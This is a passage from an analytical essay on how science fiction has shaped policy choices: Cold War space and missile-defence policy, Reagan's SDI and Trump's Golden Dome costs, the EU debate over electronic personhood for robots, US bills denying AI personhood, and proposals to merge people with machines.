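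One experiment in Maas's review indicates the size of the effect. In 2011 researchers described crime to some people as a "beast" and to others as a "virus". Most people in both groups recommended tougher law enforcement, but the majority was smaller among those who read about a virus, who gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. The participants were not officials with budgets and advisers, and crime is a much more familiar subject than AI. Maas also cites the argument that framing a weapon in terms of the injuries it causes helped the campaigns to ban landmines and blinding lasers more than it helped the campaign against "killer robots".

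### Measuring how much a debate narrows

A close reading of a strategy can show which options its writers discussed and which they left out, but not how many of the missing options they would have discussed with a different vision of the future. Governments also leave options out because those options cost too much, break a treaty or belong to another ministry.

Suppose that independent experts list ten reasonable ways to deal with some danger from AI, and that a government's strategy discusses four of them. If a similar government without the same vision of AI would have discussed five, the vision accounts for only one of the six omissions. That omission could still matter a great deal, depending on how good the option was.

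To make this comparison, researchers would need the list of options before they read the strategy, and a reasonable idea of what the government would have written without the vision. Earlier drafts would help by showing which options were dropped. Oldenburg and Papyshev suggest interviewing the people involved, who might remember why. But officials may not know what influenced them, and those who remember a film may give it too much credit because it makes a more interesting explanation.

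## How did science fiction shape American space and missile-defence policy?

In the 1940s and 1950s, American officials began planning for military action in space, where nobody had ever fought or travelled. Novelists and film-makers had already depicted space travel and space warfare. If science fiction has ever influenced which solutions a government chose, early space policy is a likely place to find an example.

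### Six jobs for an analogy

Yuen Foong Khong built his framework to explain how American leaders used historical comparisons during the Vietnam War. As Slaughter explains in *The Wrath of Khong* (2024), an analogy can help a decision-maker with six tasks: defining the situation, assessing the stakes, finding a policy, predicting its chances of success, judging whether it is morally right, and recognising the dangers of other options.

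For example, leaders often compare a crisis to Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938. The comparison casts the foreign government as an aggressor and implies a risk of world war. It suggests standing firm, and implies that firmness would have worked in 1938. It makes concessions look shameful and likely to invite further demands. An analogy can serve all six purposes and still mislead, because the new crisis may be nothing like the old one.

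Slaughter, a US Air Force officer, applied the framework to the military space policy of 1947 to 1967. Slaughter argues that officials used "future analogies" from science fiction because they had no past space conflicts to draw on. The study follows three motifs: space as a frontier, nuclear apocalypse, and the human hero in space.

Heinlein wrote of "new frontiers" in a 1950 novel about a Moon landing. Two years later the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun and several other experts published *Across the Space Frontier*, in which they imagined a crewed space station and bases on the Moon. John F. Kennedy made the "New Frontier" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. The Army planned to have an outpost on the Moon by 1966, and the Air Force later designed a crewed space station for reconnaissance, but the government cancelled both projects.

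Stories of nuclear apocalypse presented a choice between bombs in orbit and peace in space. Oscar Schachter, a United Nations lawyer, proposed in a chapter of *Across the Space Frontier* that no country should own any part of space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 adopted that principle and banned nuclear weapons in orbit. Slaughter argues that fear of an apocalypse also held back non-nuclear space weapons, while the Navy went on developing submarines that carried nuclear missiles. BAMBI, an Air Force project to destroy Soviet missiles from space just after launch, was one of the weapons held back and lost its funding in 1963.

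In stories about heroic astronauts and rebellious robots, people had to be aboard a spacecraft to control it. The Air Force spent years on crewed projects such as Dyna-Soar, an orbital glider for reconnaissance and bombing. It requested $58 million for the glider in 1961 and $106 million the next year. The crew took up room that the glider needed for cameras and bombs. Slaughter writes that officials rarely considered having people control satellites from the ground, an approach the military finally accepted in the late 1960s.

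The table summarises what Slaughter found for each job.

| Job | Frontier | Nuclear apocalypse | Human hero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the situation | Territory that a rival could seize | Orbiting bombs or peace | Astronauts or machines |
| Assess the stakes | Freedom or communism | Vivid worst cases | Not assessed |
| Suggest a policy | Control nearby space and build Moon bases | Keep nuclear weapons and national claims out of space | Put crews on military spacecraft |
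| Predict success | No | No | No |
| Judge morality | Expansion defends democracy | Leaders must try to prevent destruction | Only humans can make moral choices |
| Warn about other options | No, it allows no other options | Civilisation ends | Robots take over |

Slaughter is not quite consistent about whether the motifs helped officials evaluate the stakes. According to the study's abstract, they did not, but according to its conclusion, they gave a general framework without precise measures. Both claims fit the table, since "freedom or communism" describes a very large loss without giving anyone a way to estimate it.

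There is stronger evidence that the motifs resembled policy than that they influenced it. Slaughter often infers influence from similarities between stories and military projects, and accepts that science fiction is hard to separate from other sources of Cold War fear. The frontier was also part of American history before it was a motif in novels, so its use in policy may not have come from fiction.

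The influence of *Across the Space Frontier* is particularly hard to establish. Slaughter counts it as science fiction and finds that Kennedy's 1961 proposals to Congress matched it almost word for word. But it was closer to a set of engineering proposals than a novel, and von Braun was building the Army's rockets at the time. He could have influenced the government through his job even if no official had read the book.

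The military's long neglect of remote control is the best evidence that science fiction affected which policies officials chose. They spent money on crews when a cheaper alternative existed, and the stories had left out that option. The Air Force had other reasons to favour crews, though. Pilots ran it, crewed flights made good publicity, and the Soviet Union had put the first person into space. Officials who preferred astronauts had also heard of the alternative, because scientists such as James Van Allen argued publicly for machines.

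### Why stakes and success matter most

A government can't compare remedies without estimating the stakes and the chances of success. In the earlier example of two remedies for one problem, the calculation for each was:

net gain = *p* × *L* × *s* − *c*

*p* is the chance that the problem is real, *L* is the loss it would cause (the stakes), *s* is the share of that loss the remedy removes (its success), and *c* is the remedy's cost. Remedy B was the better choice when there was a 60% chance of losing 100.

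If the loss would be only 10, the net gain is 1.2 − 5 = −3.8 for A and 2.4 − 8 = −5.6 for B. The government should then do nothing, or choose A if it has to act. It cannot learn this from an analogy that only defines the problem, suggests B and makes B seem morally right.

The frontier motif made the potential loss (*L*) seem almost infinite. If a country that loses the race for space also loses its freedom, nearly any cost looks acceptable. But when *L* is huge, a small difference in how well two remedies work outweighs a large difference in their cost. It then matters more to estimate how well each remedy works (*s*), and the motifs didn't help officials do that.

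### From space colonies to lasers

In 1972 *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome, warned that the world was running out of resources. Enthusiasts offered space settlement as a remedy. O'Neill proposed that people live in huge rotating habitats, though his dates for these colonies proved far too early. In 1975 Carolyn and Keith Henson founded the L5 Society in Tucson, Arizona, to promote such colonies. They named it after a point in the Moon's orbit where a colony could keep a stable position. Its members hoped that colonists would build satellites to collect solar power and beam it to Earth.

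*Forces of darkness and light*, in The Space Review, describes the historian Peter Westwick's research on how the society came to missile defence. In May 1976 Keith Henson wrote, "with considerable reluctance", that solar-power satellites could also run lasers to shoot down missiles. Some members objected to putting weapons in space. By 1979 Henson was no longer reluctant, and suggested that the military pay for machines to bring asteroids into Earth orbit to serve as "space forts". In 1981 Carolyn Henson, who had once protested against war, supported space lasers in an article titled "Lase the nukes".

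This fits Kingdon's account of policymaking, in which advocates often have a solution before they have a problem for it. The Hensons wanted large structures in space, first as an answer to scarce resources and later as an answer to nuclear war. That doesn't make them insincere. Westwick finds that some space enthusiasts saw weapons as a way to pay for space settlement, some thought weapons would inevitably follow settlement, and some believed both.

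After Reagan won the presidency in November 1980, the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle formed the Citizens' Advisory Council on National Space Policy, with support from the L5 Society and the American Astronautical Society. Its roughly 50 members included the novelists Heinlein and Poul Anderson and the astronauts Wally Schirra and Gordon Cooper. Thirty of them met for a weekend in January 1981 at the home of Larry Niven, Pournelle's frequent co-author. That spring they published *Space: The Crucial Frontier*, which presented space as the answer to many American problems, including the threat of nuclear war.

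### Reagan's shield and its alternatives

Two years later, on 23 March 1983, Reagan gave the speech that led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, which gave both a strong reason not to attack. Reagan argued that Americans should not have to depend on this mutual vulnerability for ever, and proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". SDI soon became known for lasers and satellites, though the speech had specified neither, and critics called it "Star Wars".

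Several other remedies were available.

| Remedy | What it aimed to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| National shield | Stop missiles before they reached cities | Nobody knew whether it would work |
| Arms control | Reduce or limit missiles on both sides | Moscow had to agree and comply |
| Defence of missile silos | Save enough missiles to retaliate | Cities stayed exposed |
| Mobile or hidden missiles | Save enough missiles to retaliate | Cities stayed exposed, and bases needed a lot of land |

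Defending silos was much easier than defending cities. If a defence stopped half of the warheads aimed at the silos, many missiles would survive, and an enemy who expected this would have good reason not to attack. The same defence around cities would let through enough warheads to destroy the country. The United States had briefly operated a silo defence in North Dakota in the 1970s.

The choice of policy therefore depended on which vulnerability people wanted to fix. Those who worried about American missiles could choose silo defence or mobile missiles, but neither would protect the public. Reagan thought the public's vulnerability was intolerable, which left only disarmament or a shield. He thus ruled out two cheaper and better-understood options before anyone had compared their results.

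Reagan argued for SDI as a bundled proposal, but his government did not ignore the alternatives. American negotiators had been discussing missile reductions with Moscow since before his speech proposing SDI. However, SDI could undermine arms control. A 1972 treaty prohibited space-based missile defences, and a country facing a shield might build more missiles to get through it.

In 1985 Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, proposed two criteria for a missile defence. It had to be able to survive an attack on itself, and expanding it had to cost less than the missiles an enemy would add to overcome it. If each extra interceptor costs more than the missile it stops, the defender will lose an arms race even if every interceptor works.

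### Did the novelists persuade Reagan?

Members of the Council later took a lot of credit for SDI. Pournelle said they had direct access to Richard Allen, Reagan's national security adviser, who reportedly passed their report to the president. Heinlein claimed the report led directly to the 1983 speech. But Westwick found no evidence from the time that the Council played a direct role in the decision, according to The Space Review.

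Westwick attributes the Strategic Defense Initiative mainly to causes other than science fiction. Engineers had made rapid progress in electronics, radar and infrared sensors. Officials were arguing over where to put the new MX missile and whether missile submarines were vulnerable. A popular movement to freeze nuclear arsenals and a letter from the Catholic bishops put moral pressure on the government to find an alternative to threatening retaliation.

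Reagan was interested in missile defence before the Council existed. In 1979 he toured the underground headquarters in Colorado where staff watched for missile attacks, and learned that the United States could not stop even one missile. About six weeks before the speech, his military chiefs encouraged him to explore missile defences. The novelists may still have had some influence, but these events can explain the decision without it.

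The Space Review suggests that the speech may have borrowed the word "obsolete" from the enthusiasts. A 1978 book on space settlement predicted that lasers would make intercontinental missiles "totally obsolete", and the novelist Gregory Benford published a similar claim about the MX missile in 1981. This is weak evidence of borrowing, because "obsolete" is an ordinary word for a weapon that no longer works.

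There is better evidence that the enthusiasts helped build support. In 1981 the retired general Daniel Graham founded High Frontier, which lobbied for missile defence. Some of its staff came from the L5 Society and brought political experience and mailing lists. Lowell Wood, a weapons physicist and prominent L5 member, became one of the best-known advocates of SDI. He promoted the X-ray laser, a device that would use a nuclear explosion to fire beams at many missiles at once.

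Like *WarGames*, the space enthusiasts probably did more to attract attention than to shape the president's decision. Westwick does suggest one influence on the remedy, which is that SDI's planners shared the L5 Society's impatience and chose weapons in space over traditional ground-based interceptors. Such an influence would have mattered a great deal for cost, but a shared attitude is hard to trace to any one group.

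### What SDI achieved

In 1987, four years after the speech, a study group of the American Physical Society, an association of physicists, published the first thorough public estimate of whether beam weapons could work. It reviewed the lasers and particle beams that SDI was considering and found that all of them needed to improve at least a hundredfold in power and beam quality before they could be serious candidates for missile defence. The group estimated that scientists would need a decade or more of intensive research just to make an informed decision about them. It did not assess small interceptors that destroy a missile by ramming it, which SDI's managers later turned to.

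The SDI office spent $26 billion over ten years and launched more than a dozen spacecraft, according to The Space Review, but it never built a shield. One of the spacecraft, Clementine, tested missile-detection sensors while looking for resources on the Moon. Westwick also credits the programme with helping to advance reusable rockets and infrared astronomy. Nobody has worked out in detail how much of the money went on dead ends, or what the same sum would have produced if the government had spent it directly on these technologies.

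Defenders of SDI argue that it gave the United States leverage over Moscow. Some of Reagan's advisers said its purpose was to make the Soviet Union spend itself into bankruptcy, although they may have come up with this explanation only afterwards. The programme did worry Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he offered very deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement.

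The offer is good evidence that SDI gave Reagan something to bargain with. But he would not trade it, and the two leaders signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987 only after Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces who examined official Soviet documents, concluded that the programme complicated arms control. He also found that Soviet planners avoided an expensive race by looking for ways to defeat a shield instead of copying it.

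Even complete success in negotiations would not show that a shield was the best protection against missiles, because a threat to build a weapon can influence an opponent even if the weapon would not work. Assessing the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) as a bargaining tool would require comparing it with other ways of putting pressure on the Soviet Union.

### Golden Dome

Shooting down missiles from space is official policy again. On 27 January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to design a national missile defence with interceptors in orbit. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), Lair, Lewis and Stein trace these interceptors back to BAMBI and describe the plan as more or less a revival of Brilliant Pebbles. In that SDI design, each satellite would carry its own sensor and ram a missile.

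Trump's missile-defence order used the name "Iron Dome for America", which came from a real Israeli weapon rather than a film, and he soon changed it to Golden Dome. The comparison could still mislead people about the chances of success, because Israel's Iron Dome protects a much smaller country and mainly stops short-range rockets, which are much slower than intercontinental missiles.

Space-based interceptors would hit a missile during its boost phase, the few minutes when its engines are burning. An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, so at any moment most are too far from a launch site to help, and the defender must buy many for each one in range. If a missile burns out faster, interceptors have less time to reach it and the defender needs even more. Wilkins (2026), in *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome*, cites a 2025 American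 Physical Society report which found that stopping one modern solid-fuel missile could take at least 1,600 interceptors.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system like the one in Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. About 60% of that would pay for the space-based interceptors. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that the design has 7,800 satellites, enough to engage ten missiles. Each satellite would cost $22 million and last five years.

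These figures account for most of the cost of the interceptors. One set of 7,800 satellites at $22 million each costs about $172 billion. Four sets, one for each five-year period, cost about $690 billion. Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026) gives a close total of about $730 billion for the interceptors.

Dividing $730 billion by ten gives $73 billion for each missile the system could engage at once, far more than a missile costs. By Nitze's test, the interceptors would therefore be a bad investment against Russia or China, which could add missiles more cheaply. The test is less decisive against North Korea, which has fewer resources to build them.

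Published estimates for the whole project vary enormously.

| Estimate | Period | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 10 years | $185 billion |
| CBO, without space-based interceptors | 20 years | $448 billion |
| CBO, full system | 20 years | $1.2 trillion |
| American Enterprise Institute | 20 years | $3.6 trillion |

The Pentagon's figure comes from General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme and says outside analysts have not understood its design. A CBO director said in August that the Pentagon had refused to brief his office, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Programme officials did brief CBO about four months after the May estimate appeared, Bureaucracy Times reports in *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026). CBO calls its figure "one illustrative approach" and not an estimate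 of a specific government plan, Michigan Public notes in *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

*Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion price tag for Golden Dome*, from ISS Tracker, reports a CBO estimate without interceptors. This estimate is the most useful one for choosing a remedy because Congress can use it to ask what the extra $750 billion or so would buy, and whether spending that money on something else would protect more people. Senator Jeff Merkley, who requested the CBO study, had warned that "the risks of repeating history are real".

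Supporters of space-based interceptors can fairly reply that the old objections need updating. Brilliant Pebbles would have required far more launches than the rockets of its time could easily provide. Lair and colleagues accept that SpaceX and other companies have since drastically reduced the cost of reaching orbit, and that the Starlink network already has more than 10,000 satellites. They still judge space-based interceptors a poor choice, because the satellites would need constant replacement and Russia and China could find effective countermeasures. Washington Technology reports that Guetlein has conceded that the interceptors may be too expensive to build.

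The Pentagon has also narrowed its immediate aims. The Arms Control Association reports that the first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing defences to protect against attacks by smaller nuclear powers and surprise strikes on American leaders. The second stage, due by 2035, would rely on newer technology such as directed energy. Twelve contractors have passed initial ground tests in a prize competition for space-based interceptors, and flight tests begin in 2027. The Pentagon would order a full constellation only if Guetlein's office judged it feasible.

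Congress has become more cautious about funding Golden Dome. In a draft bill in November 2026, a Republican-led Senate committee sharply cut Trump's $17 billion request (Lawrence 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The committee objected that the programme relied too heavily on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass a budget bill on its own. The White House has since asked Congress to allow another $5 billion in a temporary spending measure, Aviation Week reports in *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed*.

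## Why did legal personhood dominate the European debate on robot law?

Reagan offered the public one remedy for nuclear missiles, whereas the European Parliament listed several for harm done by robots, so the debate that followed gives some indication of which kind of remedy people notice. Parliament cannot propose European Union (EU) laws itself, but it can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to do so. It did this on 16 February 2017 in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a long resolution on subjects from driverless cars to care homes. Much of the debate was about one item in the resolution, the idea that advanced robots might become "electronic persons" with a legal status of their own.

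### Who pays when a robot does harm?

The resolution's first recital, or statement of reasons, mentions Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and the robots of the Czech writer Karel Čapek. A later recital discusses Asimov's laws, which require fictional robots to avoid injuring humans, obey orders and protect themselves, in that order of priority. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) wrote that these laws apply to "the designers, producers and operators of robots", since nobody can turn the laws into machine code.

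In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), a study for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, the French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans had advised against relying on Asimov's laws of robotics. She pointed out that Asimov had kept them vague to make his plots more interesting, and that they governed robots, not engineers.

The MEPs' diagnosis is about compensation and doesn't depend on any of these stories. Under the EU's product-liability directive of 1985, an injured person had to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them. Other rules covered cases in which a manufacturer, owner or user could have foreseen and prevented the harm. The MEPs feared that a robot that learned from its own experience might cause harm for which these rules "would not make it possible to identify the party responsible for providing compensation".

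For example, a care robot might learn to rearrange a patient's furniture, and the patient might fall over a chair and break a hip. If the manufacturer could show that the robot had left the factory in good order, and the family could show that they had given it no bad instructions, the patient would have nobody to sue.

Critics thought the MEPs had exaggerated this gap. The MEPs accepted that existing law covered harm that a victim could trace to a particular person, and that some owners and manufacturers could be liable even without fault. Kate Darling, an expert on robot ethics, told Gizmodo that unpredictable behaviour was nothing new. She said that a cat also makes its own decisions and that nobody holds it legally responsible.

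### The six options

In paragraph 59, the MEPs asked the Commission to consider "all possible legal solutions" and gave six examples.

| Option | What it would do |
|---|---|
| (a) Compulsory insurance | Make producers or owners insure certain robots, as drivers insure cars |
| (b) Compensation fund | Pay victims when no insurance covers the damage |
| (c) Limited liability | Cap what manufacturers, programmers, owners or users owe if they pay into a fund or insure jointly |
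| (d) Design of the fund | Choose between one general fund and one for each type of robot, and between a single fee and regular payments |
| (e) Public register | Number each robot so that anyone dealing with it can look up its fund and the limits of its liability |
| (f) Electronic personhood | In the long run, make at least the most sophisticated robots legally responsible for damage they cause |

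Five of the six options are about insurance and funds. In an annex on what the new law should contain, the MEPs asked for compulsory insurance backed by a fund, but not for electronic persons. Elsewhere they wrote that, for the time being, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

An earlier draft by Mady Delvaux, the Socialist MEP from Luxembourg who led Parliament's work on the subject, had gone further. Delvaux (2016), in *recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, described electronic persons with "specific rights and obligations" and did not defer them to the long run. Her draft would also have let the compensation fund receive investments, donations and payments made to robots for their services. MEPs removed the rights and the payments before the final vote, which left option (b) with a "not only" but no matching "but also".

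MEPs also deleted a phrase about robots becoming self-aware, so the proposal became less like science fiction as it moved towards adoption. One would expect the opposite if the imagery had been winning votes, though it may still have helped get the idea into the draft.

### What reached the headlines

The European Parliament's press office led with ethical standards and liability for accidents involving driverless cars, not with personhood. It did so in its January release on the committee vote, *Robots* (2017), and in its February release, which EU Reporter reproduced in *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017).

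Many journalists chose other subjects. European Sources Online's *Initiative on civil law rules on robotics and artificial intelligence* (2017) lists five headlines from 12 January. The table adds four more, including AFP's *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017), Nextgov's *The EU Is Exploring Legal Personhood for Robots* (2017) and *European parliament calls for robot law, rejects robot tax*, a Reuters report shared by Kirkpatrick (2017).

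| Outlet | Subject of the headline |
|---|---|
| The Guardian | Personhood |
| Nextgov | Personhood |
| BBC News | Legal status and a kill switch |
| Daily Mail | Electronic persons, kill switches and a "Terminator-style rise of the machines" |
| AFP | Kill switches |
| Politico | Fear of the rise of the robots |
| EurActiv | "Free cash" as an answer to job losses |
| Euronews | EU-wide rules |
| Reuters | Robot law and the rejection of a robot tax |

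Four of the nine headlines mention personhood or legal status, three mention kill switches, and none mentions insurance or a compensation fund. AFP reported the insurance scheme and the fund further down in its story, but did not mention personhood.

Coverage of the kill switches is the best evidence that science-fiction imagery attracted attention. They take up one line of the annex, in a model licence under which designers should include "obvious opt-out mechanisms". Factory machines have had emergency stop buttons for decades, so journalists can hardly have chosen the subject for its novelty. Personhood is weaker evidence because it was also the most radical legal idea on the list, and reporters might have led with it even if nobody had made a film about robots. The headline about free cash suggests that money can attract as much attention as robots.

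Nine headlines are not a representative sample. To test the point, researchers would have to compare the space each proposal received in all the coverage with its space in the resolution. They would also need to account for what politicians told reporters. Delvaux said her report was not meant as a science-fiction thought experiment, according to Nextgov, but she also warned EurActiv of an "apocalyptic scenario where robots turn on their human masters".

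In Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (2017), Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, called it "a great shame" that most press reports had led with personhood. He considered the proposed code of conduct for robotics engineers the most important recommendation. The code asked researchers to submit a risk assessment with each funding application, and Winfield noted that a British standard already explained how to assess such risks. He posted the piece online himself after the publication he wrote it for did not run it. His "most" is an impression, and fewer than half of the nine headlines led with personhood.

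### The open letter and Delvaux's reply

Personhood became much more prominent in April 2018, when the Commission was about to publish its plans for AI. Nevejans feared that these might include electronic persons. In an appeal for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (2018), she said she had modelled her letter on one by Elon Musk. Delcker reported in *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (2018) that 156 experts from 14 countries had signed. By June the letter had 257 signatories, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018).

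The signatories wanted European rules on robots but objected to option (f). They wrote that its supporters were wrong to think nobody could prove liability for a learning machine. They argued that this mistake came from overrating current robots and from a view of robots "distorted by Science-Fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements".

They also made a legal argument, which UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* prints in full. It rejects three possible models for a robot's legal status:

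- A robot with the status of a human being would have human rights, such as dignity and pay, which would conflict with the rights of people.
- A company has people behind it who represent and direct it, and a robot does not.
- A trust, in which one party manages property for another, is complicated and still needs a human trustee in the end.

Delvaux replied that the experts had read only part of her report. She said Parliament had never called for the new status and had only asked the Commission to study what it would mean. Hansens reports in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* that she personally preferred a risk-based approach, which would put responsibility on whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. She told Delcker that Parliament might well conclude that electronic personality was a bad idea.

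The text of the resolution supports her. But the signatories had some reason to worry, since an idea on an official list is easier for the Commission to take up. The committee had also kept the option after its own study called it "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate", as Pinsent Masons' *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws* noted at the time. In that study, Nevejans wrote that insurance, perhaps combined with a fund, would compensate victims far more effectively, so MEPs had a comparison of the remedies in front of them. Because Nevejans wrote the study and later organised the letter, the two are not independent judgements.

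Whether science fiction lay behind the proposal is less clear. Yadav, in *Science Fiction as the Blueprint*, suggests that MEPs assumed robots might become sentient. But the resolution defines a robot's autonomy as "of a purely technological nature", and Nevejans acknowledged in her study that the draft did not tie personhood to consciousness. Some of the most fanciful images in the debate came from opponents. Nevejans asked whether a farm robot could demand leave, and whether a conscious robot might bring about the end of humanity. The signatory who wrote for RENFORCE Blog began by comparing the friendly robot in *Bicentennial Man* with the deceitful one in *Ex Machina*.

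The letter also gave the idea more publicity. The Irish Times headlined its report *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*, and Euronews ran Cuddy's *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (2018). By objecting to one option out of six, the experts made it the subject of the debate. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, describes "a small industry of think-pieces" that followed. Delvaux told Delcker that she had suggested personhood mainly to start a public debate, and she succeeded.

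### Could a robot be like a company?

Lawyers who took electronic personhood seriously had the legal status of companies in mind. A legal person is anything that the law allows to hold rights and duties, and it need not be conscious or alive. Delcker traces the idea to the thirteenth century, when Pope Innocent IV gave monasteries this status. Companies can now sign contracts, own property and face lawsuits almost everywhere. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, told Delcker that robots should have a similar status, though this would not mean that a robot "can marry another robot". She argued that the old rules would fail once machines made fully autonomous decisions.

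At a public discussion described in Maastricht University's *Should robots be given legal personhood?*, many people without legal training assumed that legal personhood would mean treating robots as human beings. Some became more open to the proposal once the organisers had explained how the law treats companies. This suggests that the word "personhood" attracted interest and hostility that a duller term, such as "registered liability fund", might not have. But even after the explanation, participants wanted to know what problem personhood would solve.

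The main difficulty with legal personhood is where the robot's money would come from. Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, who is owed €50,000. If the robot is a legal person with €20,000 in its fund, and the pedestrian can't sue anyone else, €30,000 of the loss goes unpaid. If the law instead requires the owner to carry €50,000 of insurance, the insurer pays the full amount and the robot needs no legal status.

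Supporters can answer that the law could require robot persons to carry the same insurance. The pedestrian would then receive €50,000 from the insurer under either system. Electronic personhood can compensate people only when combined with something like options (a) to (e), which can operate without it.

Personhood could also make compensation worse by protecting the people who build or own robots. Nevejans told Delcker that it would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers", and the roboticist Noel Sharkey called it a "slimy" way for them to escape that responsibility. The danger is real, since limited liability is one of the main reasons people form companies. But option (c) would also have limited what manufacturers owed, without creating a new kind of person, and it attracted far less criticism.

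The company analogy works better for contracts than for accidents. The MEPs worried about machines that choose a trading partner, negotiate terms and carry out the deal. If such a machine were a legal person with its own money, the other side would know whom it had dealt with and could sue for breach of contract. A simpler rule would bind a business to whatever its machine agrees to.

Others defended personhood on moral grounds. The sociologist James Hughes told Gizmodo that current robots had no moral standing, but that future ones might deserve rights and the letter was wrong to rule this out. This argument is separate from the question of liability, because a robot could deserve protection from harm without being a sensible party to sue. Companies, for example, can be sued although nobody thinks they can suffer.

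### What European lawmakers did instead

Some MEPs had opposed electronic personhood from the start. *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Kalogeraki, 2017) reports that the Estonian MEP Kaja Kallas, in the debate before the 2017 vote, objected to shifting all responsibility onto robots or manufacturers. Carlos Moedas, speaking for the Commission, told MEPs that it was already reviewing the product-liability directive.

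The Commission never proposed electronic persons. In 2019 an expert group it had set up concluded that they were unnecessary, because existing people and organisations could and should be held responsible for the harm. Parliament agreed in its resolution of 20 October 2020 on civil liability for AI. It saw no need to give AI systems legal personality, the option that had received the most attention, since the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It proposed that the operators of high-risk systems be liable even without fault and be required to carry insurance, which had been the first option on the 2017 list.

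Lawmakers then dealt with the problem of proof directly. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 replaces the 1985 law and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it was defective. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity would make it excessively difficult for the victim to prove the defect or the causal link, a court can presume either one once the victim has shown that it is likely.

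In the care robot example, the patient could therefore sue the manufacturer over behaviour the robot had learned at home. The patient would still have to show that a defect was likely, and might lose if the robot had behaved reasonably and the fall was bad luck. The directive narrows the gap that MEPs described in 2017 but does not close it.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people sue when someone was at fault, for example in how they used an AI system. It would have let courts presume, in certain conditions, that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. Victims who cannot blame a defective product still depend largely on national law.

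Little evidence suggests that the argument over personhood delayed these laws. The Commission had begun its review of product liability before the open letter, and the AI Liability Directive failed years after Parliament had dropped the idea of electronic personhood. The idea received a great deal of attention on the policy agenda, but officials did not choose it as a remedy, which is consistent with Kingdon's account.

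### American bills against AI personhood

Several American states have since passed laws to stop AI from becoming a legal person. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, and both laws also deny personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from being legal persons, owning property, running companies or marrying. Oklahoma's House Bill 3546, introduced in 2026, would also deny personhood to AI.

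The Ohio bill's ban on running companies addresses a real legal question. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, put software in control of it under the company's operating agreement, and then leave. The software would not be a legal person, but it could use the company's legal powers. Legislators might reasonably want to prevent this before anyone tries it on a large scale. The ban on marriage addresses a much less pressing problem, but it appeared in headlines about the bill.

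A law that only denies personhood leaves open whom an injured person can sue. Ohio's bill also makes owners and users, and in some cases developers and manufacturers, responsible for harm. But the injured person still needs evidence to win a case and a defendant who can pay. The useful models are the European rules on disclosure and presumptions, which help with evidence, and the compulsory insurance that MEPs put first on their list in 2017, which helps with payment.

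## How does merging people with machines compare with other answers to advanced AI?

Another idea familiar from science fiction is to connect people's brains to computers so closely that the two become one. This would change people, whereas electronic personhood would change the law to accommodate machines. Elon Musk and Sam Altman have both proposed such a merger as an answer to the dangers of advanced AI. Both have also co-founded companies that develop brain-computer interfaces, devices that turn brain signals into commands for a computer. Some of these devices can send signals back to the brain.

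### The case for merging

Musk told a technology conference in June 2016 that people would need "neural laces" in their brains to keep up with AI, according to Fortune's *Tech CEOs Declare This the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). SwissCognitive (2017) quotes him as saying that he did not "love the idea of being a house cat" and that the best solution might be to add "an AI layer" to the brain. He founded Neuralink in 2016.

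The term "neural lace" comes from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which people have laces but vastly more intelligent machines called Minds run society. People are safe there because the Minds are kind, and the laces don't keep anyone in charge. So even if fiction counted as evidence, the novels would be poor support for Musk's plan, though he may have borrowed only the name.

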